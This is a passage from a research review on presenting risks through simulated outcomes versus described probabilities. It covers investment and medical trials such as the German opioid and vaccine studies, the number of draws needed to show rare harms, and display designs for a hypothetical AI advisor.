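Studies 3 and 4, with 349 people each, compared only the risk tool and the description. Study 3 gave clearer instructions and labelled the histogram's vertical axis. Study 4 removed the slider's starting position, which might have nudged people towards an even split, and raised the average bonus from £0.42 in Study 1 to £0.61. The groups did not clearly differ in either study.

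Pay and recruitment also seem unlikely to explain the conflict. Most of Kaufmann's participants were paid about as much as those in the replication, and both sets of samples included many people with investing experience. The replication had more women (about 64%, compared with 53%), but in Bradbury's main experiment men and women both took more risk after sampling.

The number of decisions is a more plausible cause. Participants in the original experiments and in Bradbury's student experiments did not have to manage the investment after choosing, while those in the replication knew they would make 20 decisions. The tool had no clear effect even on their first allocations, but this may have been because people choose differently when they can soon change their minds. The German experiment fits this explanation, since participants made their first allocation for the full seven years and learned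 about the later half-yearly decisions only at the end of that day.

The replication also used quarterly returns, so the original stock's 8.95% a year became 2.16% a quarter. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that the smaller number may have made the stock less attractive. Quarterly outcomes also make losses look more common. If returns follow a bell curve, the Study 1 stock would lose money in about 39% of quarters but only about 12% of five-year periods.

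Participants may have confused these two risks. When asked how often the stock would lose money over five years, the groups' answers averaged 38% to 40%, about three times the true rate and almost exactly the quarterly one. By contrast, the Germans in Bradbury's experiment drew seven-year results, only 17.2% of which were losses. Earlier research on myopic loss aversion, the tendency to avoid risk when viewing results over short periods, also suggests that the period matters. A direct test could show people quarterly and five-year histograms of the same stock.

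The developer of an AI advisor can easily overlook the choice of what period each simulated return covers. A user saving for retirement could look through fair samples of monthly, yearly or 20-year returns and reach a different conclusion from each.

### Probability puzzles, forecasts and animated charts

Simulation has worked better on problems with a correct answer. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, asked when people judge probabilities more accurately from experience than from a description. Their problems included the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and a prize is behind one of them. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, though many people think it makes no difference. Someone who switches in 30 simulated games will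 win about 20, and can see the answer even if they can't derive it.

Soyer's *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* describes two experiments. In one, people with different levels of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems with and without simulated outcomes. In the other, people made investment decisions from a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another. In both experiments, even people with little statistical knowledge answered accurately after going through simulated outcomes, and many preferred this format.

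Regression results can mislead experts too. In *Econometrics and decision making*, Soyer and Hogarth gave standard regression output to 257 academic economists, and many underestimated the uncertainty. Suppose a regression estimates very precisely that a project will earn £10,000 on average, but individual projects vary around that average with a standard deviation of £20,000. If the results follow a bell curve, about 31% of projects will lose money. The estimate of the average doesn't show this risk, but a manager who draws 20 simulated projects will probably see about six losses.

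These puzzles suit simulation because the important outcomes, unlike a crash with a 2% chance of happening, are common enough to appear in 20 or 30 draws. Their answers also do not depend on how much risk someone is willing to take.

In *Communicating forecasts*, Hogarth and Soyer (2015) propose that forecasters give decision makers a simulation model to experiment with. Someone planning a building project, for example, could change the start date and see how often the simulated work finishes before winter. *Providing information for decision making* compares description, simulation and mixtures of the two, and ends by identifying gaps in what researchers know about how best to communicate probabilities.

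Hypothetical outcome plots apply a similar idea to charts by animating simulated outcomes one at a time instead of showing an average with an error bar. A plot of two treatments might show A ahead in most frames and B ahead in the rest, so viewers can judge how often each does better. Hullman, Resnick and Adar found in 2015 that people compared uncertain quantities much more accurately with these animations than with static charts. For most questions about a single quantity, the animations were no better. They may therefore be more useful to a user comparing two plans than to one who wants to know the risk of a single procedure.

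None of these experiments used an AI advisor. Participants used fixed programs that drew outcomes from a known distribution, and they could not ask what an outcome meant or request a different comparison. An AI advisor that answers such questions might make a simulation easier to understand, but it could also influence the decision in ways these experiments did not measure.

### Whether taking more risk shows better understanding

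Bradbury and colleagues see the move towards riskier products as an improvement. Their students had overestimated the chance of a loss, and some may have avoided shares for that reason. Correcting the mistake should lead those students to take more risk. The students were also no less satisfied with their results after taking more risk, which Bradbury and colleagues interpret as a sign that they did not regret the added risk.

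However, the evidence on satisfaction is weak. Students rated their satisfaction after a single simulated year, and the index made money in more than three-quarters of years. An investor who misunderstands a risk will often be satisfied until the bad outcome happens.

In *Which measures predict risk taking in a multi-stage controlled investment decision process?*, Bachmann, Hens and Stössel (2017) had 320 German adults invest before and after seeing at least 200 simulated outcomes. Participants put about 4 percentage points more in the risky asset after the simulation. Those whose answers about extreme returns had improved tended to increase their investment more, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants' tolerance for risk explained how much they invested, and their dislike of losses was the best predictor. How well they understood the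 risk did not explain the amount at any stage.

The replication offers a more direct test because it included both a good stock (from Study 1) and a bad one (from Study 2). Bonuses averaged less than a pound, so participants had little reason to fear losses and could expect to earn the most by putting everything in the good stock and nothing in the bad one. Better understanding should therefore have increased investment in the good stock and reduced it in the bad one. Readers put slightly less in the bad stock than in the good one (47% compared with 51%), while people who used the risk tool put slightly more in the bad stock (56% compared with 53%). These differences are small, and both groups were far from the best strategy, but there is no sign that the tool helped people tell a good risk from a bad one.

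Jessica Hullman (2024) argues in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* that many experiments comparing displays are uninformative because they define the decision too loosely. Studies that count any increase in risk taking as a success have this problem, because a display that leads people to take more risk regardless of the odds will look helpful in every experiment where shares are the better investment.

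Companies that sell investments may also prefer tools that encourage risk. Behavioural Finance Solutions, a private company, helped fund both of Bradbury's studies, and the 2015 paper mentions a large European online bank that was introducing a similar simulator. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but developers should test whether a simulation helps users with bad investments as well as good ones, and check whether people can estimate the chance of a large loss.

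## Trials of simulated outcomes in medicine

Most investment experiments use small sums of money, so they provide little evidence of how people act when they face a real risk themselves. Medical trials come closer to testing this. Germany's health ministry funded the largest group of them, four trials on strong opioids (painkillers such as morphine). About 80% of Germans who take these drugs for more than three months have chronic pain unrelated to cancer, although the national guideline cautions against long-term use for such pain.

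The trials covered patients, pharmacists, general practitioners (GPs) and pain specialists, with 300 people in each group. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to a fact box and half to an "interactive simulation". Both formats gave benefits and harms per 100 people and compared strong opioids with other painkillers or a placebo. The fact box hid each number until the participant moved the mouse pointer over it, so that this format was interactive too. The simulation's play button started an animation of how benefits and harms changed over 12 months of treatment. Participants could also drag a slider to a particular month and switch individual outcomes on or off.

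### What people learned about opioids

Participants estimated how many of 100 long-term users would have each of six outcomes, before and immediately after seeing the information. *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids* (Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for pharmacists, and *The Role of Simulated-Experience and Descriptive Formats on Perceiving Risks* (Wegwarth, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022) reports those for patients. At the start, pharmacists estimated on average that 84 in 100 users would have at least 30% less pain, and patients estimated 79. The figure in the evidence review behind the trials was 41. The table shows the mean estimates afterwards.

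| Outcome per 100 users | True number | Pharmacists, fact box | Pharmacists, simulation | Patients, fact box | Patients, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% less pain | 41 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 44.5 | 48.7 |
| At least 30% better physical function | 60 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| Nausea, constipation or vomiting | 65 | 48.7 | 45.1 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Dizziness | 27 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
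| Falls or fractures | 8 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Misuse or addiction | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

The fact box did better on pain relief and digestive side effects, the only two outcomes for which the formats clearly differed in either trial. For the two least common harms, the mean estimates were close to the true values in both formats. The simulation displayed exact counts rather than random samples, so no participant could miss a rare harm by chance.

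Patients learned far more than pharmacists did. Pharmacists who had just seen the number 41 still gave an average answer of 67, which Wegwarth and colleagues attribute partly to time pressure during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pharmacists may also have trusted their own experience more than a table, although the patients also had plenty of experience with the drugs. When the researchers counted any answer within 10% of the true number as correct, patients who saw the fact box got about 59% of the six questions right, and those who used the simulation got 51%. Both groups of patients had started with less than 10% of their answers correct.

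The format hardly affected the accuracy of the doctors' estimates. Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues (2022), in *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats*, counted answers within 15% of the true number as correct. For pain relief, 8.7% of GPs were correct after the fact box and 4.7% after the simulation, but chance could easily produce that difference. Pain specialists were hardly better, at 9.3% and 6.7%. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a clear difference. When estimating falls and fractures, 30.0% of pain specialists were correct after the fact box and 14.7% after the simulation.

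Only about 10% of pharmacists and patients, and fewer than 5% of doctors, used the simulation's interactive features to replay it or filter the outcomes. Nearly everyone else watched it once, as a short animation.

Patients in both groups came to view opioids much less favourably. Before the trial, 91.4% thought the benefits outweighed the harms. Afterwards, 52.0% of those who saw the fact box and 44.7% of those who used the simulation thought so. The simulation group made less accurate estimates, but did not view opioids more favourably than the fact box group.

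### What they reported doing nine months later

When the researchers contacted participants again after nine months, 123 of the 150 patients in the fact box group and 118 of the 150 in the simulation group replied.

| What patients reported | Fact box | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped taking strong opioids | 7.3% | 15.3% |
| Reduced their intake | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| No change | 58.5% | 43.2% |
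| Started another therapy | 26.8% | 39.8% |

Straight after seeing the information, similar shares of the two groups wanted to change their opioid use (51.3% of the fact box group and 54.7% of the simulation group). By the follow-up, more patients in the simulation group reported changing it (about 57%, compared with 41% of the fact box group).

The percentages for stopping represent 9 people in one group and 18 in the other. A difference that small could disappear in a larger trial. It also relies on patients' own reports, and many may have felt they ought to give up the drug. The follow-up questions covered opioid use and other therapies, but not how much pain patients were in.

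Doctors reported how many of every 100 chronic pain patients they gave each treatment. The table shows how those numbers changed between the start of the trial and the follow-up. Of the 300 GPs and 300 pain specialists, 214 GPs and 212 specialists completed the follow-up.

| Treatment | GPs, fact box | GPs, simulation | Specialists, fact box | Specialists, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opioids | −2.2 | −3.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
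| Weak opioids | +1.4 | −3.8 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| Measures to reduce opioid use | −0.4 | +1.9 | −0.6 | +6.5 |

After adjusting for differences at the start, Wegwarth and colleagues estimate that the simulation led both kinds of doctor to prescribe strong opioids to about 2 fewer patients in 100 than the fact box did. Doctors had been prescribing them to between 22 and 27 in 100, so the effect is modest but could matter across a health system. This is the best-supported behavioural result in the four trials, because it comes from a direct comparison of the two formats and appears in two separate groups of doctors. However, it too relies on self-reports, which nobody checked against prescription records.

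The evidence from the pharmacist trial is weaker. Only the 184 pharmacists who already advised such patients about alternatives to opioids were eligible for the follow-up, and 133 took part. A smaller share of the simulation group returned (61 of 93) than of the fact box group (72 of 91). At nine months, the two groups did not differ in how often they recommended any of the four alternatives.

The simulation's advantage among pharmacists appears only in the changes within each group. Pharmacists who used it reported small increases in recommending physiotherapy, lifestyle changes and psychotherapy. Those who saw the fact box reported an increase for lifestyle changes and a decrease for psychotherapy. The contrast is clearest for psychotherapy. The simulation group recommended it to 8.8 patients in 100 at the start and 11.1 at the end, while the fact box group went from 13.7 to 12.0. The simulation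 group improved more, but it started lower and was still slightly lower at the end. Groups that differ by chance at the start tend to move closer together even without an intervention.

The way the researchers asked pharmacists and doctors about their behaviour may also have made it seem to match their intentions. At the follow-up, each participant saw the intention they had stated nine months earlier and moved a slider if their practice had been higher or lower. Anyone who left the slider alone counted as having followed through. This makes small differences harder to trust, but it does not explain why the formats' results differed, because both groups answered in the same way.

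Wegwarth and colleagues speculate that the simulation might change behaviour more than the fact box because people who watch the animation notice that pain relief fades while serious harms build up. This could give them a reason to stop treatment before the harms occur. If so, the simulation may have worked because it showed more clearly how benefits and harms change over time. A fact box with separate columns for one, six and twelve months might have a similar effect.

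### Vaccine information for hesitant adults

In the opioid trials, the simulation made people less willing to use a treatment. *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text* (Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues, 2023) later tested whether a simulation could make people more willing to accept one. The study recruited 1,255 unvaccinated German adults in the spring of 2022 who were undecided about the COVID-19 vaccine. It randomly assigned 604 to an interactive simulation and 651 to a text with the same content. Both formats compared infections, hospital stays, intensive care and deaths among 100,000 vaccinated and 100,000 unvaccinated people in four age groups, and included side effects.

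| Change after seeing the information | Simulation | Text |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to have the vaccine | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Less willing to have the vaccine | 9.7% | 10.8% |
| More favourable view of benefits against harms | 32.6% | 18.0% |
| Less favourable view of benefits against harms | 7.3% | 11.0% |

The simulation had a much larger effect on people's judgement of the vaccine than on their willingness to have it. The 4.2-point difference in willingness has a margin of error of about 4 points before any statistical adjustment. Health care workers, whom German law by then required to have the vaccine, were more likely than other participants to improve their view of it but only about half as likely to become more willing to have it.

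Random assignment also left the groups unequal. At the start, 55.0% of the simulation group thought the vaccine's harms outweighed its benefits, compared with 47.8% of the text group. The simulation group was also less educated, less satisfied with the government's handling of the pandemic and more worried about long-term side effects. Wegwarth and colleagues adjusted for these differences and argue that the study may understate the simulation's effect, because dissatisfied people were harder to persuade. This is plausible for willingness to be vaccinated. But dissatisfaction did not predict who changed their view of benefits and harms, and the simulation group had more room to improve because it started with a more negative view.

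The study did not test what participants had learned from the numbers or track who got the vaccine. It therefore shows that the simulation was more persuasive, but not whether it was more informative.

Risk information presented as text may be easy to skip. Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions*, tracked which information 1,200 Americans looked at before deciding whether they would accept each of eight vaccines. As in the opioid fact box, participants had to move the pointer over each item to see it. People opposed to vaccination looked at none of the evidence in 18% of their decisions, compared with 7% for supporters. Some participants read about a side effect without checking how likely it was, and those decisions more often ended in refusal. An animation that shows each harm at its true frequency would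 make the probability harder to miss. That might explain the simulation's effect on hesitant people, though Fuławka and colleagues did not test a simulation.

### Lung scans shown one by one

*Shared Medical Decision Making in Lung Cancer Screening* (Fraenkel, Peters and colleagues, 2016) tested a display that showed the results of 250 people one at a time. It was tested on 254 people at a lung clinic in Connecticut before their appointments. The study is useful to developers considering whether an AI advisor should show individual patients, because the opioid and vaccine simulations offer little evidence on that.

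Everyone first read what happens to 250 heavy smokers who have lung cancer screening. One avoids dying of lung cancer, 3 die of it even though the scan detects it, 91 have a false alarm, and 155 have a normal scan. One group received only these numbers. Another also saw a grid of 250 squares, coloured to match them. A third watched 250 slides of scans, each for one second. The slides were a representative set that matched the stated numbers exactly, and only their order was random.

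| | Numbers only | Numbers and grid | Numbers and slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that false alarms far outnumber cancers | 39.3% | 62.8% | 66.7% |
| Knew that about 35 in 100 have a false alarm | 31.0% | 52.3% | 32.1% |
| Favourable beliefs about screening (4 to 20) | 14.3 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| Thought heavy smokers should have screening | 86.9% | 82.6% | 89.3% |

People who watched the four minutes of slides learned that false alarms were much more common than cancers, but they were no better at saying how common false alarms were than people who had only read the numbers. The grid, which people could take in at a glance, helped with both questions.

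Fraenkel and colleagues had expected the slides to make people less keen on screening, since only one slide in 250 showed a life saved. Instead, the slide group held more favourable beliefs about screening than the grid group. The differences in whether people recommended screening or wanted it themselves went in the same direction but could easily be due to chance. Patients may have seen the 155 normal scans as good news, while the researchers had thought of them as wasted tests. Only the slide group saw real scans, and they spent longer on the information, which could also have affected the results.

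If the explanation about good news is right, the 98 simulated patients out of 100 who come through the 2% procedure safely may reassure a user who looks through them all, even when the sample is exactly representative. Fraenkel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tyszka and Sawicki (2011) that fits this explanation. Female students who saw photographs of children with and without Down's syndrome worried less about the condition than students who read its probability.

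### Diagnostic tests and the value of a picture

Simulation may help more when people have to combine several probabilities. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result to 9% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people tested, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those 10 test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. Only 9 of the 98 people with a positive result, or about 9%, therefore have the disease, though many people guess far higher.

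Armstrong and Spaniol (2017) showed younger and older adults a slideshow of individual cases for problems of this kind. Participants understood test results better after the slideshow than after reading the probabilities, although other studies of simulated test results have not found this advantage. The simulation has to show enough positive results to work. Among 100 random people who take the test in the example, about ten will test positive, and on average fewer than one of those will have the disease. An advisor should instead draw its cases from people who test positive and tell the user that it has done so.

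Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, note that the comparison group in the slideshow experiment saw only numbers, so some of the benefit may have come from having any picture at all. They reviewed 181 studies of graphics that communicate health probabilities to the public, 24 of which used animation or interaction. Compared with a still picture, simulated experience did not improve people's knowledge, recall or sense of the risk, and it often did not change their intentions.

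One tool in the review drew outcomes at random. In a 2018 study of knee replacement by Fraenkel and colleagues, patients could spin a pointer as many times as they liked on a dial divided according to how often people improved, did not improve or had side effects. This spinner is similar to the button in the running example, and it did no better than a still graphic.

Ancker and colleagues reviewed only studies of lay adults, so their conclusion does not cover the trials with doctors and pharmacists. They also allow that researchers may not yet have tested the best designs. When an advisor explains a single medical risk, there is currently better evidence for using a grid of 100 figures than an animation.

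### Interaction without random draws

Despite their name, the German "interactive simulations" displayed known frequencies rather than outcomes that a computer generated by chance. Everyone who pressed play saw the same counts, so the displays were closer to an animated fact box than to a sample of outcomes.

The trials therefore cannot show whether random sampling changes medical decisions. The opioid simulation differed from the fact box in its movement, pictures and emphasis on time, and the vaccine simulation replaced plain text with something people could explore. Any of these differences might have produced the results. Interactivity is a less likely cause in the opioid trials, where most participants' only interaction was pressing play. None of the medical studies used an AI advisor, and neither did the investment experiments.

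An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving everyone the same facts about the same months of treatment. One group would read a table of counts, and another would watch the counts change. Two more groups would see patients drawn at random, one by pressing a button for each patient and the other by watching them appear automatically. If only the groups with random draws behaved differently, the cause would be sampling. If everyone who saw movement behaved differently, an advisor could use an animation with exact counts and avoid sampling error.

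### Whether the simulation was effective or manipulative

In the patient trial, the group with the less accurate estimates reported the larger change in behaviour. Wegwarth and colleagues recommend a fact box when the goal is to give patients exact knowledge for an informed choice, and a simulation when the goal is to help them reduce or stop a risky drug. To follow this advice, someone must first decide what the patient should do.

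The simulation was arguably effective. A patient can make a sensible decision without knowing whether 41 or 49 people in 100 get pain relief. Patients learned from both formats that opioids help less and harm more than they had believed, and about half of each group then wanted to change. The simulation group was more likely to follow through, so the format may simply have helped people act on a decision they had already made. Among doctors, the simulation changed reported prescribing with almost no loss of accuracy.

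A critic could reply that the simulation influenced patients in some way other than by improving their understanding, and that it looks beneficial only because the guideline and the researchers both favour fewer opioids. A drug company could build a similar animation that emphasises the early months of pain relief. Some of the 18 patients who stopped may have been benefiting from the drug. If a format is good at producing whatever change its designer wants, a large change in behaviour is not evidence that it helps patients.

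A better measure is whether people's decisions match their own values, because neither the accuracy of their estimates nor the amount they change can settle the question. Before showing any information, researchers could ask patients how much constipation, dizziness and risk of addiction they would accept in return for less pain. Patients who care most about pain relief should be more likely to stay on the drug than those who care most about side effects. If the simulation makes this difference larger than the fact box does, it is helping people act on their values. If it makes both groups stop more often by the same amount, it is pushing patients toward stopping regardless of their values.

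Researchers could also test the same display on a treatment worth having and one worth avoiding, as the investment replication did with a good and a bad stock. Together, the German studies are somewhat encouraging, because simulations moved people towards a vaccine that health authorities recommended and away from drugs that the guideline warned against. But the two simulations had different designs and comparison groups, and in each case the researchers knew which direction they hoped for. A trial that tested both treatments with the same display would be more convincing, especially if it used prescription records and asked patients about their pain at the follow-up.

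## Choosing how many outcomes to show and what to put beside them

The German simulations avoided sampling error by displaying exact counts. If a developer instead shows users random outcomes, they have to decide how many are enough, which depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

### The arithmetic of rare events

If a harm has probability p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p. Draws are independent, so the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula gives the 67% chance of seeing no complication in 20 draws.

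The same formula gives how many draws a user needs to have a chosen chance, c, of seeing the harm at least once. Setting 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ equal to c and solving for n gives n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For a 95% chance of seeing a complication that occurs in 2% of cases, ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 is 148.3, so the user needs 149 draws.

| Probability of the harm | Draws for an even chance of seeing it | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
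|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 35 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 3,466 | 14,978 | 23,024 |

For rare harms, dividing 3 by the probability gives almost exactly the number in the 95% column. The bottom row is the vaccine example from Hertwig and Wulff. Their chart's caption gives the seizure rate as 2 in 100,000, but this must be an error, because at that rate it would take about 34,700 injections to have an even chance of seeing at least one seizure.

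Seeing a complication once does not show the user how common it is. For example, one complication in 20 draws looks like a 5% risk, even if the rates all users see would average 2%. Most users see a rate below that average, and a minority see one far above it. Wulff and colleagues point out that small samples of rare events are generally skewed this way.

Sampling error also shrinks slowly as the number of simulated patients grows. If the true complication rate is 2% and each user sees 100 random patients, 13% of users see no complications, 27% see exactly two, and 14% see four or more, which is at least double the true rate. Reducing the typical sampling error to 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of the risk, takes 4,900 patients.

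### How long people will keep watching

Few people will press a button 149 times. In one experiment in Wulff and colleagues' review, making the payoffs ten times larger raised the typical number of draws from 11 to 33. Even a user who used all 33 draws on the procedure would have a 51% chance of seeing no complication. People draw only one or two more times when losses are possible. They also draw less from each option when there are many. People choosing among 32 options made about 34 draws in total, or roughly one per option, so a user comparing dozens of funds this way would learn almost nothing about the risk of each.

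People see far more outcomes when the computer plays them automatically. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) showed online participants a new outcome every 0.4 seconds while they answered questions about a chart. The median participant saw 89 outcomes per chart, in about 36 seconds. At that speed, 149 simulated patients would take about a minute. These participants could earn bonuses for correct answers, so ordinary users may stop watching sooner.

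Pictures that need more attention must be shown for longer. Fraenkel and colleagues chose one second per lung scan after testing the slides on pilot participants. Their slides represented 250 people rather than the 1,000 in the US National Cancer Institute's guide, because 1,000 slides would have taken almost 17 minutes. They could not use 100 people because one life saved in 250 would have become 0.4 of a life.

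The developer can use these figures to judge which risks suit random draws. With 20 draws, a user has at least a 95% chance of seeing a harm only if its probability is 14% or more. With 89 draws, the minimum probability is about 3.3%, so even the automatic display has too few draws to give a 95% chance of showing the 2% complication.

Showing more draws would not eliminate errors, because people are poor at turning what they see into a number. On one of Hullman and colleagues' questions, the true answer was 5%, or 95% for participants who got the mirror-image version. People who watched the animation were wrong by 14 percentage points on average. Someone who counted perfectly over 89 draws would usually be within about 2 points, so most of the error must have come from how people judged the frequencies. Participants who watched more outcomes were also no more accurate.

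### Four ways to compose a set of outcomes

Random drawing is only one way to choose the simulated patients. The table compares it with three others.

| Design | What it conveys well | How it fails | What the advisor must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | How much luck varies from one group of patients to another | Most small samples contain no rare harm | The number of draws, the stated probability, and how often a sample this size contains no harm |
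| Representative set: 100 patients, exactly 2 with complications | The size of the risk | It looks as if every 100 patients will include exactly 2 complications | That the designer fixed the counts, and any outcome too rare to include |
| Full deck: the same 100 patients, dealt in random order | The size of the risk, and the fact that nobody knows who will be harmed | Users who stop early lose the exact frequencies | The size of the deck and how many cards remain |
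| Weighted set: 10 patients with complications and 10 without | What the complication can be like | Users may ignore the weights | The true share that each group of patients represents |

Random draws are the only design in which two users with the same risk can see very different outcomes. This is a drawback if the advisor should treat its users alike, but it helps teach users how little a small sample proves. A user who draws 20 patients five times and gets 0, 1, 0, 0 and 2 complications sees how much small samples vary, which a single percentage does not show.

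A representative set also works for amounts, such as investment returns. The designer divides the distribution into slices of equal probability and takes one value from each. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) describes animations that use 20 such values, each standing for 5% of the probability. A still version, the quantile dot plot, draws one dot per slice. According to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), people estimate probabilities more accurately from these dots than from a smooth curve. But 20 slices are too coarse for rare disasters. If the designer takes the middle value of each slice, the lowest value shown is the 2.5th percentile, so a crash with a 2% chance doesn't appear.

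Fraenkel and colleagues' slides worked as a full deck because a medical assistant watched each participant sit through all 250. A user at home could leave at any time. Someone who looks at 20 cards from a deck of 100 that contains 2 complications has a 64% chance of seeing neither, close to the 67% for independent draws. Once both complications have appeared, every remaining card is safe, and a user who notices might conclude that real complications also run out. Even a user who sees every card may not choose like someone who has read the odds, since complete samples shrink the description–experience gap but don't close it.

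Weighted sets are most useful when a harm takes several forms. "Serious complication" might mean an infection that clears up in a week or a second operation, and a user who sees only one or two complications cannot learn how much they vary. In the table's example, the 10 patients with complications together stand for 2% of all patients, and the other 10 stand for 98%. Each patient without complications should therefore count 49 times as much as each patient with them. Statisticians use the same method, called importance sampling, to study rare events with fewer simulations, but their software applies the weights. A user has to apply them by intuition while looking at a screen on which half the patients are harmed.

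There is good reason to doubt that people can do this. Hertwig and Wulff describe a 1982 experiment in which people who imagined committing an armed robbery and getting arrested then rated those events as more likely. This evidence is indirect because the experiment involved no samples or weights. The types of animated and interactive graphics that Ancker and colleagues identify in their review don't include weighted sets. Until someone tests the format, it would be safer to separate the two questions. The advisor could first show a grid with 2 of 100 figures coloured, then offer examples under a heading such as "If a complication happens, what might it be?"

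### Putting numbers and pictures beside the outcomes

The simplest thing to put beside a sample is the risk as a count. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, which covers ways of explaining fracture risk, recommends "X out of 100 people like you" because people find this easier to understand than a percentage. It adds that grids of figures reduce denominator neglect, which is noticing how many people are harmed but forgetting how many there were in total. Showing simulated patients one at a time makes this mistake more likely, because a complication is easier to remember than the number of uneventful cases. A running tally such as "1 complication in 20 patients so far" would help, provided the stated probability stays next to it.

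Some designers have tried to make a grid convey the feeling of chance. Witteman, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues (2014), in *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics*, made coloured rectangles appear one by one at random places in a grid and then settle together at the bottom. Participants understood the risk as well as they did without the animation, and their sense of danger matched their actual risk more closely. This improvement came mainly from the 8% of participants at very high risk, who waited while 31 rectangles appeared. A user with a 2% risk would see only two, so they might not benefit. In a 2012 study that Ancker and colleagues review, people were worse at picking out the larger of two risks when the figures moved, and they preferred the still version.

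An advisor can also hide the outcomes and let the user search for them. In a 2011 experiment by Ancker, Weber and Kukafka, people clicked on squares in a grid until they uncovered someone with the condition. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, reports that this narrowed the difference in perceived risk between people who were good with numbers and people who were not. The game also produced stronger emotional responses. One concern is that every player stops on a bad outcome. With 2 complications hidden among 100 squares, the first turns up after 34 clicks on average, but a user may find one on the third click and stop there. The game should uncover the rest of the grid when the user finishes.

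An assistant might also have good figures for one treatment and simulated outcomes for another. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) tested the equivalent with gambles in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*. Participants weighed outcomes and probabilities differently when they read about both options than when they sampled both. When they read about one and sampled the other, this difference disappeared, and they showed no general preference for either format. They also tended to draw more from the sampled option than people who had two options to sample. The analysis allowed for sampling error by using the frequencies each person had seen, but a user who happened to see no complications would still be comparing one treatment's real risk with an apparent risk of zero for the other.

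Researchers know less about showing a stated probability and a sample of outcomes for the same option, which is the combination that matters most here. *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting* notes that relatively few studies have combined described and experienced risks, and that researchers know little about how people combine the two.

### When the probability itself is uncertain

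All the designs so far assume the complication rate is exactly 2%. In practice, the rate is an estimate from a limited number of patients. If 2 of 100 patients in a study had complications, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. If 20 of 1,000 did, the range narrows to between 1.3% and 3.1%. (Both ranges cover 95% of the probability and assume every rate was equally plausible before the study.) An advisor that simulates patients at a 2% complication rate would show the same thing in both cases.

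Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 2%, but the true rate may be anywhere from 1% to 5%. If the computer picks a new rate for each simulated patient, the user can't see this uncertainty in the results. For example, if it picks 1%, 2% or 5% with equal probability, each patient has an average risk of about 2.7%, and the results look exactly like draws from a fixed rate of 2.7%, no matter how many patients the user sees.

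The computer has to keep the rate fixed within each set and change it between sets.

| If the true risk is | Complications in a representative set of 100 | Chance that 20 random draws show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (low) | 1 | 82% |
| 2% (best estimate) | 2 | 67% |
| 5% (high) | 5 | 36% |

Small random samples are a bad choice for this purpose because more than a third of users would see no complications in 20 draws even at the highest rate, 5%, and some would see more at 1% than at 5%. Showing three grids of 100 figures side by side avoids the problem. The advisor should also explain where the range comes from and how plausible each grid is. Otherwise, hopeful users may pick the grid with one coloured figure, and anxious users may pick the one with five.

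*Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization With jk-Plots* (2026) applies a similar idea to data in general. Its charts show the observed data with several models that could plausibly have produced them. For a coin tossed ten times, the method calculates how well each possible bias explains the results. With more tosses, the plausible models become more alike, so the viewer can see what extra data would add.

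Forecasting models may give different predictions for an investment or project. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* describes two ways to show this: an animation with one model's prediction in each frame, and a chart with one line per model. In either case, the advisor should keep differences between models separate from chance. If each frame shows one random outcome from a different model, the user cannot tell whether the outcomes vary because the models differ or because of chance.

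### When small risks add up

The formula for the chance of missing a harm in a sample also gives a person's chance of avoiding it over repeated exposures. If a patient needs the procedure with a 2% complication risk once a year for ten years, the chance of no complications is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one. If the true risk is 1%, the ten-year figure is about 10%, and if it is 5%, the figure is about 40%, so a range of 4 percentage points for one procedure becomes a range of about 30 points over ten years.

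This calculation assumes that the outcome of each procedure is independent of the others. If complications always happened to the 2% of patients with a particular weakness and never to anyone else, the ten-year risk would still be 2%. An advisor should therefore say whether it assumes independence, since this can change the estimated risk ninefold.

People find it hard to learn about accumulating risks from their own lives. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of smoking. Lung cancer deaths are very rare among young smokers and rise steeply later, so nearly everyone's early experience suggests little to worry about. Hertwig and Wulff propose that simulated experience might convey the build-up of risk over repeated exposure better than a description, but they leave the question to future research.

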